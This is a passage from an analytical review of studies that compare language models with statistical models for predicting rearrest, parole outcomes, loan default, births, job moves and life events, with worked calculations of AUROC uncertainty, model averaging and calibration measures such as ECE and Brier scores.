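Tan and colleagues then added the defendant's COMPAS score to the prompt, or the 20 workers' votes, or both. They call this in-context learning, but the prompts contained no solved cases, only other predictions about the same defendant. The table gives accuracy, again without race:

| Model | Description only | With votes | With COMPAS score | With both |
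|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.0% | 63.8% | 66.7% | 66.1% |
| GPT-4o | 63.0% | 66.4% | 68.0% | 66.9% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 63.5% | 65.9% | 66.1% | 67.3% |
| Mistral NeMo | 62.2% | 64.0% | 66.3% | 66.3% |

The paper, later retitled *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models*, can therefore be quoted on either side of the question. With the description alone, no language model beat COMPAS, though GPT-3.5 Turbo tied it at 65.2% when the prompt included race. With the COMPAS score in the prompt, every model beat COMPAS by one to three percentage points. The 2024 abstract mentions only the second result, so a reader could easily conclude that language models predict better than COMPAS.

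Some of this gain may be due to the cut-off. When given the COMPAS score, Llama matched the COMPAS decision for 93.5% of defendants, and its share of yes answers was 6.5 percentage points lower than COMPAS's, so all of its changes must have been from yes to no. The error rates imply that about 37 of the 65 changes were right. Raising the COMPAS cut-off from 5 to 6 would also change answers only from yes to no, without a language model. Tan and colleagues report COMPAS at only one cut-off, so we can't tell how much of the gain this would produce.

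GPT-4o's best result is harder to explain this way, because the model changed about 25 answers from no to yes as well as about 94 from yes to no. It gained 28 correct answers overall, more than chance would usually produce in one comparison. But this result had the highest accuracy among 16 combinations of model and prompt that included the COMPAS score.

Tan and colleagues also write that all four models, when given both the votes and the score, outperformed the workers. That is true of the runs that included race, but there the models led workers who also knew the defendant's race by only about one percentage point, well within what chance could produce. In the runs without race, only Llama was ahead.

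### Race, photographs and warnings about discrimination

COMPAS had a false positive rate of 41% for Black defendants in this sample and 25% for White defendants. The four language models, which were not given defendants' race, averaged 51% and 40%. The gap between the two groups was smaller for the language models, but they wrongly flagged more people in both.

Different rearrest rates explain part of these gaps. The published error rates imply that police rearrested about 57% of the Black defendants and 37% of the White ones. A model that uses prior convictions and age will usually flag more people in the group with the higher rearrest rate, including more people who are not rearrested. Whether that makes the gaps acceptable depends partly on why the rearrest rates differ.

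Adding race to the prompt reduced the average false positive rate to 47% for Black defendants and 38% for White defendants, so the gap narrowed only slightly, from about 11 percentage points to 9. (The paper's text gives 41% for White defendants, but the four models' rates in its table average 38%.) Tan and colleagues conclude that race information undoes some of the bias, but the effect differed by model. The gap fell from 10 percentage points to 2 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 13 to 5 for Llama, but it rose from 10 to 16 for GPT-4o and from about 10 to 13 for Mistral NeMo.

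The photographs came from a research database of volunteers' faces. An earlier study had matched them to the defendants by demographic group, so they contained no real information about any defendant. GPT-4o's accuracy nevertheless rose from 63.0% to 65.3% with a photograph, and its share of yes answers fell from 60% to 49%. A placeholder image had almost the same effect. Llama's share of yes answers fell from 60% to 36% with a photograph and to 25% with the placeholder. When the prompt also included race, it fell to 7% with the placeholder.

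Tan and colleagues suggest that including any picture makes GPT-4o answer yes less often. But they also changed the instructions in the photograph tests, telling the model that it was a judge, because GPT-4o otherwise refused to answer most of the time. That instruction alone could have made the models answer yes less often. Testing them with the judge instruction but no picture would distinguish the two explanations.

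The anti-discrimination prompt told the models that using race, gender, age or any other protected characteristic would be illegal. It had very different effects on different models:

- GPT-3.5 Turbo, when it knew the defendant's race, went from 47% yes answers to 8%. It missed 88% of the people who were rearrested.
- GPT-4o hardly changed. With race in the prompt, its accuracy rose by about one percentage point.
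- Llama said yes more often, and its accuracy fell from 63.5% to 59.9%. Its false positive rate rose by about 10 points for both Black and White defendants, so the gap between them barely changed.

GPT-3.5 Turbo's false positive rates were nearly equal after the warning, at 5% for Black defendants and 3% for White ones. This looks fair only because the model had almost stopped flagging anybody. The warning also told the models to ignore age, which helps predict rearrest, so even a model that followed it perfectly would probably lose some accuracy.

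### GPT-5 and the parole transcripts

The Broward descriptions give a language model little information that a formula doesn't already use. A parole hearing provides much more, because the board questions the applicant about the crime, their time in prison and their plans. A broken-leg fact, one that the formula omits but that should override its prediction, may well come up.

Laqueur and Copus prompted seven language models to assess the risk of rearrest from 113 hearing transcripts. They compared the predictions with those of a machine learning model trained on 4,000 cases with 91 administrative variables. GPT-5, released in August 2025, outperformed the machine learning model without any training on arrest outcomes for the task. The paper is forthcoming, and its abstract does not give the size of GPT-5's lead or the number of people rearrested.

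The baseline is probably strong. It appears to be the model that Laqueur and Copus built in *An Algorithmic Assessment of Parole Decisions* (2022), since both have 91 variables. They used the records of 4,168 men released on parole in New York between 2012 and 2015, with variables including age, race, sentence length, prison, time served and arrest history. The software trained a random forest, a second tree-based method and a form of logistic regression that drops unhelpful variables. It then weighted each method by how accurate its predictions were for men it had not been trained on.

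The 2022 model had an AUROC of 0.79 for any arrest within three years and 0.72 for a violent felony arrest. The developers of COMPAS describe 0.70 to 0.75 as good in this field and 0.76 or more as excellent. If this model was the baseline, GPT-5 beat a stronger baseline than COMPAS. The model was also trained on local data if the transcripts came from the same parole board.

### How much can 113 cases show?

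A standard formula by Hanley and McNeil estimates how much an AUROC would vary from one sample of people to another. Suppose that 20% of the 113 were rearrested, which is about 23 people, and that a model's AUROC is 0.70. Call the AUROC $A$, the number rearrested $n_1$ and the number not rearrested $n_0$. The standard error is

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)+(n_1-1)(Q_1-A^2)+(n_0-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_1 n_0}}.$$

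Here $Q_1=A/(2-A)$ approximates the chance that two random rearrested people both score higher than one random person who was not rearrested. Similarly, $Q_2=2A^2/(1+A)$ approximates the chance that one rearrested person scores higher than two who were not. With $A=0.70$, these are 0.538 and 0.576, so

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{0.21+22\times0.048+89\times0.086}{23\times90}}\approx0.066.$$

The 95% interval would run from about 0.57 (barely better than guessing) to 0.83 (excellent). If 40% were rearrested, the standard error would still be about 0.05.

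One model's lead over another is a little easier to measure, because both models are tested on the same 113 people and tend to make some of the same mistakes. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference would also be about 0.066. GPT-5 would then need a lead of about 0.13 to rule out chance by the usual standard, which would be a very large improvement over a good baseline.

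Testing seven language models makes it more likely that one will beat the baseline by chance. If all seven and the baseline were equally good, and each was equally likely to come first, a language model would come first seven times out of eight. This matters less if Laqueur and Copus chose GPT-5 as the main test before seeing the results, or if its lead was large.

### Was it the transcript?

GPT-5 read the hearing transcripts, while the baseline used administrative variables. The transcripts come from before release, so they cannot reveal the outcome as a hospital discharge summary can. But they may contain other predictions of reoffending, such as scores from COMPAS, which New York's parole board uses. In 2021 the Vera Institute of Justice, a research and advocacy group, was able to report from 168 transcripts that most of the people denied parole had low COMPAS scores. If the 113 transcripts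 also mention the scores, GPT-5 had some of the same help as the models in the Broward experiment.

A statistical model can also learn from text about prisoners. *Recidivism and Peer Influence with LLM Text Embeddings* (Nath, Hong and colleagues, 2025) used 80,000 to 120,000 written messages in which residents of low-security facilities praised or corrected one another. Embeddings of these messages predicted reoffending with 30% higher accuracy than facts recorded before entry alone. The messages were more recent than those facts, so part of the gain may come from knowing how residents behaved during their stay, which staff could record in coded fields. Still, the result suggests testing whether GPT-5 predicts parole outcomes better than a statistical model that uses embeddings of the transcripts as well as the 91 variables.

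Hearing the applicant is not enough to produce good decisions about risk. New York's commissioners took part in the hearings, yet Laqueur and Copus found in 2022 that parole decisions were only weakly related to predicted risk. They estimated that the board could have more than doubled its release rate without raising the arrest rate. The commissioners may have been trying to punish serious crimes as well as predict new ones, so we can infer little from this about how well they could have predicted rearrest if that had been their only aim.

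### Only released people can be rearrested

Suppose two men have identical administrative records. At their hearings, one describes a job offer and a place to live, and the other says he plans to go back to his old associates. The board releases only the first man, so only his outcome enters the data. A statistical model trained on that data associates this kind of record with low risk, which may be wrong for the second man. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

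The missing outcomes for people who weren't released affect the test of GPT-5 as well as the training of the baseline. A language model might correctly rate the second man as a higher risk, but a test on released people doesn't count that prediction if he stays in prison, so it understates the value of the transcript. The test could also overstate that value, because a model that ranks released people well may make worse predictions for the kind of person the board refuses to release. The board granted parole in just under 20% of cases between 2012 and 2015, so the people missing from the data greatly outnumber those in it.

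Laqueur and Copus checked how much this mattered for their 2022 model:

- Among men denied parole who had a second hearing, they compared the release rate at that hearing with the model's predictions for the first. The board released 24%, compared with a predicted 20%. If something outside the data had made these men much less likely to get parole, the rate should have been lower than predicted.
- They tested the model on 6,784 men who were denied parole and later left prison when their sentences expired. It predicted arrests accurately overall but slightly underestimated violent ones.
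- In 2017 the release rate rose to 31%, so the board was probably releasing some people it would have kept in prison earlier. The model's predictions of violent arrests in the first year held up for this larger group, though it slightly underestimated other arrests.

These checks suggest that the problem is manageable for a model that uses administrative variables. They don't show the same for GPT-5, because its predictions depend on the hearing, which the board also used to decide whom to release. The men released when their sentences expired would be a good test, since the board had turned them down and their later arrests are on record. There are 60 times as many of these men as there were transcripts in the GPT-5 study.

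### Rearrest depends on the police too

These studies all count a person who commits a crime and is never caught as not having reoffended, and a person arrested by mistake as having reoffended. Two neighbourhoods might each have 100 released men, 40 of whom use illegal drugs. If police arrest half of the users in the first and a tenth of those in the second, they make 20 arrests in the first and 4 in the second. A model given only each man's neighbourhood would then have an AUROC of 0.69, although the men in both neighbourhoods used drugs at the same rate.

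A tabular baseline can learn such a pattern from past arrests, through fields like race or prior record. A language model may learn it from a place name in a transcript and from training text about policing there. Testing both models against arrests does not remove the problem, because a model that predicts police activity better scores higher. GPT-5 could therefore have beaten the baseline by better predicting behaviour, policing or both.

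Laqueur and Copus partly address this in the 2022 paper by predicting violent felony arrests separately. They cite studies in which surveys of crime victims suggest that racial gaps in violent arrests mostly reflect differences in involvement in violent crime, while police enforce drug laws less evenly. But violent arrests are rarer. If one person in ten had one, a sample of 113 would include about 11 such people, too few to compare two models usefully.

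They also argue that including race can make a risk model fairer. If police arrest Black people more readily, a prior arrest is weaker evidence about a Black applicant than about a White one, and a model that includes race can adjust for this. But the model learns how much to adjust from later arrests, which may have the same bias.

A smaller problem is that Tan and colleagues asked whether a defendant would commit another crime, but scored the answer against arrests. Many crimes lead to no arrest, so a model could correctly predict a new crime and still be scored as a false positive. This might be one reason most of the language models predicted a new crime so often, although the workers answered the same question and predicted one at about the true rearrest rate.

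### Do the stated reasons explain the predictions?

Laqueur and Copus say one advantage of language models over actuarial formulas is that they can give reasons for an individual case. This would matter a lot in parole, where an applicant who knows why their score is high can correct a factual error or work on the problem before the next hearing. But Laqueur and Copus found that GPT-5's stated justifications did not reliably explain its predictions.

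A language model can give a plausible reason for a risk estimate even if the fact it mentions didn't affect the estimate. For example, it might estimate an applicant's risk at 40% and mention his lack of a stable home. Researchers can test that reason by editing the transcript to give him one and asking again. If the estimate stays at 40%, housing probably made no difference, and an applicant who spent two years arranging a home because of that explanation would get the same score.

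These explanations are hard to interpret. In one reply in the Broward study, GPT-4o wrote that the defendant's being a Black man "may also be a factor to consider" and then predicted that he would not reoffend. Tan and colleagues point out that the reply does not make clear whether or how race affected the prediction. They could learn more by changing the prompt and comparing the answers across all 1,000 defendants.

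The weights in a logistic regression show exactly how much each field added to the score, so it does not have this problem. The parole baseline is harder to explain because it combines several methods, one of which averages 1,000 decision trees. Its users would also need to change one variable at a time to see what mattered for a particular applicant, but it would not generate a convincing explanation that might be wrong.

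## How do they do on loan default, births and jobs?

Statistical models trained on past borrowers predict loan default better than language models, including one from 2026, that are given the same information. A fine-tuned language model predicted births almost as well as the best statistical model, but mainly because the text it was given included another statistical model's prediction. Language models have done best at predicting a person's next job, where the names of the jobs are themselves informative.

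In nearly all of these studies, software generated the text from coded fields, so the text can't contain a rare but decisive fact that the fields omit, as a doctor's note or a parole hearing might. If a language model predicts better here, it must be for another reason, such as the order of events in a person's life or what the model learned about the words in training.

### Three small models and 396,000 loans

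AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) compared LightGBM with three small open language models from 2024 in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*. They used about 396,000 loans from LendingClub, a US online lender, made between 2007 and 2016. They trained LightGBM on 80% of the loans. They gave the language models no labelled examples and asked them for the probability that each borrower in the other 20% would repay. Every model had the same 21 fields, including income, debts and the purpose of the loan. They removed the borrower's address, job title and own title for the loan from the data.

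| Model | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| LightGBM and Gemma combined | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| LightGBM alone | 0.73 | 0.91 |

The AUPRC values make the predictions look much better than they are. AlMarri and colleagues counted repayment as the outcome, and 80% of borrowers repaid, so random guessing would score 0.80.

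The fields also included the interest rate and LendingClub's own risk grade for each loan, from A1 (safest) to G5 (riskiest). Ranking the loans by grade alone would therefore predict default better than chance. AlMarri and colleagues give no AUROC for the grade alone, so we can't tell how much any of the four models added to the lender's judgment.

### Why combining two models made the predictions worse

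Combining LightGBM with Gemma, presumably by averaging their probabilities, gave a lower AUROC than LightGBM alone. For example, LightGBM might give a 0.85 chance of repayment to a borrower who repaid and 0.75 to one who defaulted, which is the right order. If Gemma gives them 0.60 and 0.80, the averages are 0.725 and 0.775, which is the wrong order. Averaging can also correct pairs that LightGBM ranks wrongly, but it raises AUROC only if it corrects more pairs than it reverses.

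This depends on how much worse the second model is and on how often the two make the same mistakes. If each model's scores follow a bell curve with the same spread, an AUROC corresponds to a gap between the average scores of people who repaid and people who defaulted, measured in standard deviations. The gap is about 0.87 for LightGBM and 0.62 for Gemma. If $r$ is the correlation between the two models' scores among borrowers with the same outcome, the gap for the average is

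$$d=\frac{0.87+0.62}{\sqrt{2+2r}}.$$

With $r=0$, the gap is 1.05 and the AUROC rises to 0.77. The benefit disappears when $r$ reaches about 0.5, and the AUROC falls to 0.70 as $r$ approaches 1. The correlation is probably well above 0.5, because both models use the same 21 fields and rely heavily on the lender's grade. The reported 0.70 is the lowest value the formula can give, so Gemma's probabilities may also have varied more than LightGBM's, which would give them more weight in the average.

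Unequal weights would avoid the problem. An analyst who used past loans to choose the weights would give Gemma very little weight, and the combination should then do about as well as LightGBM.

### Which fields did the models use?

AlMarri and colleagues also used a method called SHAP to estimate how much each field affected the predictions for 250 loans. SHAP replaces a loan's fields with typical values in random orders and records how the prediction changes. The most influential fields were similar for all the models and included the grade, income and interest rate, even though the language models had not been given any past loans.

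The language models were worse at estimating how much each field matters. Loan length was the third most important field for LightGBM but had almost no effect on Gemma or Qwen. Gemma relied most on the broad letter grade, while LightGBM relied more on the finer sub-grade.

The language models treated a high interest rate as a bad sign, but LightGBM treated it as a slightly good one. LightGBM's pattern seems backwards, since lenders charge risky borrowers more. But LightGBM also had the sub-grade, so the pattern may reflect differences among loans with the same sub-grade and different rates. A language model that marks a borrower down for a bad grade and again for the high rate that comes with it may be counting the same risk twice.

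Gemma's account of its own reasoning was unreliable here too. According to that account, a high debt-to-income ratio makes repayment less likely, but high ratios raised Gemma's predicted chance of repayment.

### Does a newer language model do better?

In *When Does a Classifier Help an LLM?*, Datta and Prahallad (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5, a much newer and stronger model, on a public dataset of 30,000 credit card clients, 22% of whom defaulted. They gave Claude 12 labelled clients in the prompt and turned off its extended reasoning. They trained the statistical models on 24,000 clients. Claude and the statistical models then made predictions for the same 2,000 other clients.

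| Model | AUROC | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.733 | 0.247 | 0.366 |
| Random forest | 0.790 | 0.373 | 0.479 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.719 | 0.473 | 0.498 |
| Claude with only the eight most useful fields | 0.723 | 0.543 | 0.529 |
| Claude with those fields and the forest's prediction | 0.782 | 0.491 | 0.524 |

Claude came close to logistic regression on AUROC but was well behind the random forest. Telling it to act as a trained random forest made no significant difference. Claude identified fewer defaulters when Datta and Prahallad replaced randomly chosen labelled examples with the cases that were hardest for the random forest to classify.

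They emphasize that Claude had higher recall and F1 than the forest. This is mostly an effect of the cut-off, because Claude flagged about 20% of clients and the forest only 12%. In the same paper, simply giving defaulters more weight in training, which makes a forest flag more people, raised the forest's F1 to 0.538 on the full test set of 6,000 clients. That is higher than any of Claude's F1 scores, although Claude's come from the smaller set of 2,000.

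Adding the forest's prediction to the prompt raised Claude's AUROC from 0.72 to 0.78, which was still below the forest's by a small but statistically significant 0.008. GPT-4 also nearly matched the statistical model on emergency admissions once it was given that model's prediction. Datta and Prahallad also tried the reverse, adding Claude's prediction to the forest's inputs, and the forest's AUROC hardly changed. They suggest that Claude's prediction only repeated what the forest could already get from the same fields. The study used one dataset and one set of examples for each prompt, so small differences between the prompts could be due to chance.

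An older test with GPT-3.5 had similar results. Yang (2024), in *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models*, trained XGBoost on 94,605 LendingClub loans from 2013 and tested it and GPT-3.5 on 10,000 later loans. About 12% of the borrowers defaulted. When told to act as the borrower, GPT-3.5 predicted default for 1.7% of borrowers and had an AUROC of 0.505. When told to act as a credit expert, it predicted default for 36% and reached 0.546. Adding the statistical models' predictions to the prompt and asking GPT-3.5 to simulate a discussion among several experts raised its AUROC to 0.627, still below XGBoost's 0.643. GPT-3.5 answered only yes or no, which tends to lower AUROC because borrowers with the same answer are tied.

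Yang nevertheless argues that GPT-3.5 contributed information of its own. In a combined forecast of each loan's return on investment, GPT-3.5's forecast received about 5% of the weight and a boosted-tree forecast received the rest. GPT-3.5's weight differed significantly from zero only when its prompt included statistical models' predictions of whether and when the borrower would default, so the extra information may have come from those models.

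A larger language model is not always better at this task. *Evaluating LLM Understanding via Structured Tabular Decision Simulations* (2025) reports accuracy on Give Me Some Credit, another loan dataset. With no labelled examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right for 79% of people and GPT-4.1 mini for 55%, but DeepSeek-Llama-8B, a much smaller model, was right for 83%. These figures can't show whether any of the three would beat a statistical model, because that comparison needs a statistical model's predictions for the same people. As with the Broward County records, all these loan datasets are public, so the language models may have seen them in training.

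Some lenders also have text written by borrowers. Datta and Prahallad cite a project by Sanz-Guerrero and Arroyo that turned borrowers' descriptions of their loans into a risk indicator. This work is closer to the studies of clinical notes, because a description might mention a new job or a divorce that isn't recorded in any field. A lender could also add such an indicator to a statistical model as a column.

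### Writing a biography from government records

Loan records mostly describe a person at one moment. Government registers follow people for decades, and a row of columns may be a poor way to represent a life. Verhagen, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *The Book of Life approach*, wrote software that turns a person's records in the Dutch population register into a text biography, which they call a book of life. Here is a short invented one:

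> Sex at birth: male. Birth year: 1990. From 5 January 2016 until 2 May 2019, he lived as a parent in an unmarried couple with children. From 3 May 2019 until 30 June 2020, he lived alone. From 1 July 2020, he lived in a married couple without children.

The register stores each of these periods as a separate entry with a start and end date. To fit them into one row for a tabular model, somebody has to decide what to keep. The ready-made table in the Dutch project kept only the household type at the end of 2019 and 2020. For this man, those two columns would show that he lived alone and then with a spouse, but not when he separated from his first partner.

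An analyst could add a column for the time since the last separation, but would have to think of it first. A book of life can include the dates, and the language model can learn which ones matter. It can also include details about other people, such as the ages of everyone the man has lived with. The researcher chooses which records to include, which other people to describe and how to word the sentences. Verhagen and colleagues generated about 100 million books this way, in many versions, for 4 million people.

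The text still comes entirely from coded records, so it doesn't mention whether the man wants another child, or anything else he might have told an interviewer. Books of life therefore test whether a language model can make better use of sequence and context when it has no free text to draw on.

### Who will have a child?

*Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a competition called Predicting Fertility, or PreFer. Teams used data up to the end of 2020 to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. About 4 million people were available for training and over a million for testing, and 15% had a child. The register part of the competition ran from July to October 2024, and each team could enter it only once.

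One team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on books of life and called the model Cruijff. Another trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, from scratch on life events written in a symbolic code. The table shows these and some of the other entries.

| Model | Input | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | About 100 columns chosen by hand | 0.59 |
| Cruijff | Books of life, plus a boosted-tree prediction | 0.57 |
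| Transformer trained from scratch | Sequences of coded life events | 0.57 |
| LightGBM | Columns describing the person, relatives, neighbours and colleagues | 0.57 |
| Cruijff with CatBoost's prediction | Books of life, plus the winner's prediction | 0.50 |
| Logistic regression | Six demographic facts | 0.19 |

The winning team used CatBoost with little tuning. They chose columns based on ideas about what affects fertility, and added others about family members and unmarried partners.

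Cruijff finished only 0.02 behind, but its books contained a short phrase giving a probability from a boosted-tree model trained on the ready-made table. According to Sivak and colleagues, the team attributes the result mainly to that probability. A version without it did worse in the team's own tests. The description of the entry gives no F1 for the boosted trees alone, so we can't tell whether the rest of the book improved on the trees' prediction.

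*Language Models for Predicting Life Outcomes*, a 2026 conference abstract by Satish, Hafner and colleagues, describes the same work more favourably. It reports that Cruijff beat a simple demographic benchmark when given plain books, and improved when the books included the tree model's predictions, but it gives no scores. If the benchmark was the logistic regression in the table, with the same cut-off, it was very easy to beat.

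That regression used a cut-off of 0.5. When only 15% of people have the outcome, few of them get a predicted risk above one half, so the model misses most of the births. Predicting a child for everyone would have a precision of 0.15 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of

$$\frac{2\times0.15\times1}{0.15+1}\approx0.26.$$

This is better than the benchmark's 0.19, but the benchmark would probably have done much better with a cut-off chosen to maximize F1. Cruijff and CatBoost both used such cut-offs, so the comparison between those two is fairer.

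The team also made a combined entry by adding the winning CatBoost model's probability to the books. Cruijff scored 0.50 on it, but would have scored 0.59 if it had simply copied the probability and used the same cut-off. Sivak and colleagues later rescored the models without 7,699 people whose household type in 2020 might have been partly inferred from a birth in early 2021, which would be leakage. CatBoost fell from 0.59 to 0.58 and the main Cruijff entry from 0.57 to 0.54, but the combined entry fell from 0.50 to 0.36. Those people account for only 4% of the births, and removing them could lower an F1 of 0.50 by about 0.03 at most. Some other problem must have affected at least one of the combined entry's two scores, so neither is a good guide to whether Cruijff improves or worsens a statistical prediction.

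### Was it a fair test of the biography?

Cruijff's team had limited time and computing power, so it kept each book to about 1,000 tokens, or three pages. The submitted version included demographic facts, up to ten past addresses and only the most recent household period, so it would have left out the first two periods in the invented biography above. A longer book might have shown more benefit from the sequence of events. Satish told Persaud, in an interview for a Princeton blog, that the method had not yet been shown to do better than the classic approaches, but that researchers had spent far longer developing those.

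Another team's transformer, trained from scratch, did no better than CatBoost at predicting births, even though it used detailed sequences of events, including events in the lives of parents and partners. The team trained it on about 19 million life sequences before adapting it to predict births, so a lack of data is unlikely to explain the result. For this outcome, about 100 well-chosen columns seem to contain most of what these methods could find in the sequences.

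The models may have needed different information. Sivak and colleagues estimate that chance in conception and pregnancy would limit even a very well-informed model to an F1 of roughly 0.88 to 0.96 on the register data, far above the 0.59 achieved. The five best models all missed the same 21% of people who had a child.

The competition also had a survey part, where the data included people's answers about whether and when they wanted a child. A logistic regression using only those answers scored 0.64, although it had fewer than 1,000 people to learn from. The best survey model, which used XGBoost, scored 0.76. Births were more common in the survey sample, which raises F1, but after adjusting for this, the XGBoost model still scored 0.63. It was also more accurate than the register model when Sivak and colleagues tested both on the same people. Asking people about their plans seems to have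 helped more than any way of rearranging their official records.

### What job comes next?

The best evidence that words help comes from predicting jobs. In *LABOR-LLM* (2024), Athey, Brunborg and colleagues used US government surveys that follow workers for many years. They wrote each worker's history as résumé-like text, then fine-tuned Llama 2, a 2023 model, to predict the next word. The task was to give a probability for each of 335 occupations the worker might have next.

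A language model predicts one token at a time, so the probability of a job title is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If, after reading a résumé, the model gives "nurse" a probability of 0.20 as the next word, and "practitioner" a probability of 0.30 after "nurse", then "nurse practitioner" has a probability of 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06. Repeating this for all 335 titles gives a probability for each one.

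The fine-tuned Llama 2 predicted better than CAREER, the previous best model and a transformer built specifically for this task. CAREER's developers trained it on 23 million résumés, then fine-tuned it on the same kind of survey data, and it had beaten the standard models from labour economics. It is a stronger baseline than a demographic regression, but it isn't a boosted-tree model, the baseline in most of the other studies.

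Llama 2 needed fine-tuning to predict jobs well. Without it, the model generated plausible jobs, but its probabilities were less accurate and it sometimes generated titles that were not on the list. Including example résumés in the prompt helped, but not enough to match the fine-tuned model. Athey and colleagues also trained a logistic regression on Llama's embeddings of the career histories, but its predictions were worse than the fine-tuned model's own probabilities.

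They then replaced the job titles with numeric codes, and the fine-tuned model's predictions became much worse. Each job still had its own code, so a tabular model would have lost nothing. But a language model has learned from its training text that a nurse is more likely to become a nurse practitioner than to become a welder, and it can't get this from two unfamiliar numbers. Part of the loss may be because language models handle strings of digits poorly, but the result is hard to explain unless the words were useful too.

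This kind of knowledge is probably more useful for predicting jobs than births because there are so many possible job moves. With 335 occupations, there are 112,225 (335 × 335) combinations of current and next job, including staying in the same one. A survey of some thousands of workers will contain no examples of most of them. A statistical model that treats each job as a separate code therefore has little to learn from, while a language model can use what it has learned about similar jobs. PreFer, by contrast, had one yes-or-no outcome and hundreds of thousands of births to learn from.

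The amount of data mattered for Llama too. The version with 13 billion parameters predicted better than the one with 7 billion when both had the same training data. But when Athey and colleagues added workers from other surveys to the smaller version's training data, it predicted better than the larger one. Predictions also got worse when the résumé covered fewer than ten periods of a worker's history, so the model was using more than the last job or two.

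### Predicting the next event in a life

In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to education, family and health, and compared their model with ordinary tabular baselines. They used data on about 65,000 people from a long-running German survey. They wrote each life as a dated list of events, such as finishing an apprenticeship, marrying or receiving a diagnosis, and fine-tuned Mistral Small 3.1, an open model with 24 billion parameters. The resulting model, also called LifeSentence, was given each history up to a random point and predicted the next event and the person's age when it happened.

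| Model | Right event | Right event and age | Average error in age when the event was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| LifeSentence | 61.6% | 35.3% | 1.15 years |
| XGBoost | 58.2% | 15.0% | 1.78 years |
| Logistic regression | 52.9% | 8.6% | 2.22 years |

LifeSentence beat XGBoost by only about three percentage points at predicting which event would come next, but it was much better at predicting the timing. When it got the event right, it also got the exact age at which it happened right 57% of the time, compared with 26% for XGBoost.

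The baseline's design may explain some of this difference. Suppose half of the people in a given situation have their next event within the same year, and the rest have it four years later on average. A model that predicts the average delay, two years, will rarely be exactly right, while one that predicts the most likely delay, zero, will be right half the time. A language model that writes out an age usually gives a likely value, while a regression model usually gives an average. If XGBoost treated age as an ordinary regression problem, it was at a disadvantage on this measure regardless of what the models had learned.

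The format of the history given to XGBoost also matters, as it did with the hospital time series. Columns for the time since the last birth, job change or diagnosis would give XGBoost much of the information about the sequence of events that LifeSentence gets from the text. The comparison is therefore less clear evidence for using text than the job-title experiment, in which Athey and colleagues changed only the words.

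When death was the next event, LifeSentence also predicted it more often than XGBoost did, 29.8% of the time compared with 10.3%. Most of its misses were predictions of a medical diagnosis, which is a reasonable mistake because illness often comes before death. But this measure leaves out false alarms, so a model can score higher by predicting death more often. The task also takes for granted that some event will happen, and the model only has to predict which one. A doctor or an insurer usually needs the chance that a person will die within a fixed period, which this task doesn't measure.

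## Can a language model's probabilities be used as risks?

A language model's probabilities usually can't be used as risks unless somebody has checked them against local outcomes and corrected them. In most tests, language models given no labelled cases rank people fairly well, but their probabilities are too high, too low or too extreme. A simple correction fixes much of this, but it requires labelled cases, and the main attraction of a zero-shot model is that it works without them.

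Whether this matters depends on the decision. A hospital with ten free intensive care beds can give them to the ten highest-ranked patients and ignore their exact probabilities. But a doctor considering a drug with dangerous side effects needs to know whether the patient's risk without it is 3% or 30%.

### Measuring calibration

Cruz and colleagues give the standard definition. A model $f$ is calibrated for a population if, for every score $r$ that it gives,

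$$P(Y=1 \mid f(X)=r)=r,$$

where $X$ is what the model knows about a person and $Y=1$ means that the person had the outcome. Of all the people who get a risk of 0.3, for example, 30% should have the outcome.

Since few people get exactly the same score, researchers sort them into bins of similar scores and compare the predicted and actual number of outcomes in each bin. Here is an invented example with 100 patients:

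| Average predicted risk | Patients | Predicted deaths | Actual deaths | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 50 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.40 | 30 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.80 | 20 | 16 | 12 | 4 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the sum of the gaps, ignoring their direction, divided by the number of people. Here it is 13/100, or 0.13.

A low ECE does not make a model useful. A model that gave all 100 patients a risk of 0.20, the true death rate, would have an ECE of zero but an AUROC of 0.5. ECE is also unreliable in small samples. Even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.05 on these 100 patients, because the number of deaths in each bin varies by chance.

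### What a constant forecast scores

The Brier score reflects both ranking and calibration, so it helps to know what a model with no ability to rank would get. Suppose a share $p$ of people have the outcome and the model gives everybody the same risk $q$. Its Brier score is

$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=p(1-p)+(q-p)^2.$$

The best constant forecast is the outcome rate $p$, which scores $p(1-p)$. This is 0.25 when half of people have the outcome and about 0.01 when 1% do.

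The formula explains how GPT-3.5 got a Brier score of 0.06 on Brown and colleagues' MIMIC-IV intensive care task even though its AUROC was only 0.52. If about 6% of the patients went to intensive care, giving every patient a risk of 6% would score 0.056, slightly better than GPT-3.5. The true rate was probably not much higher than 6%, because a model that ranks patients almost at random can hardly beat the best constant forecast. At that rate, a constant forecast of about 46% would get GPT-4's score of 0.219, so GPT-4 must have given high risks to many patients who did not go to intensive care.

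Brown and colleagues' calibration curves show both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 far from the ideal line on this task, and CatBoost almost on it. The Brier score, which they treat as a measure of calibration, would instead make GPT-3.5 much better calibrated than GPT-4.

On the Vanderbilt discharge task, the Brier scores were 0.384 for GPT-3.5, 0.251 for GPT-4 and 0.134 for CatBoost, where lower is better. GPT-4 therefore did no better than a forecast of 50% for every patient, which scores exactly 0.25 whatever the outcome rate.

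Statistical models can fail in the same way. *Pathogen prevalence, feature composition and cross-centre generalisability of machine learning diagnostic models* (2026) reports an average Brier score of 0.0838 for a model that predicts which microbes are causing an infection. Using each microbe's overall frequency as the predicted probability for every patient would score 0.0847.

### The local outcome rate

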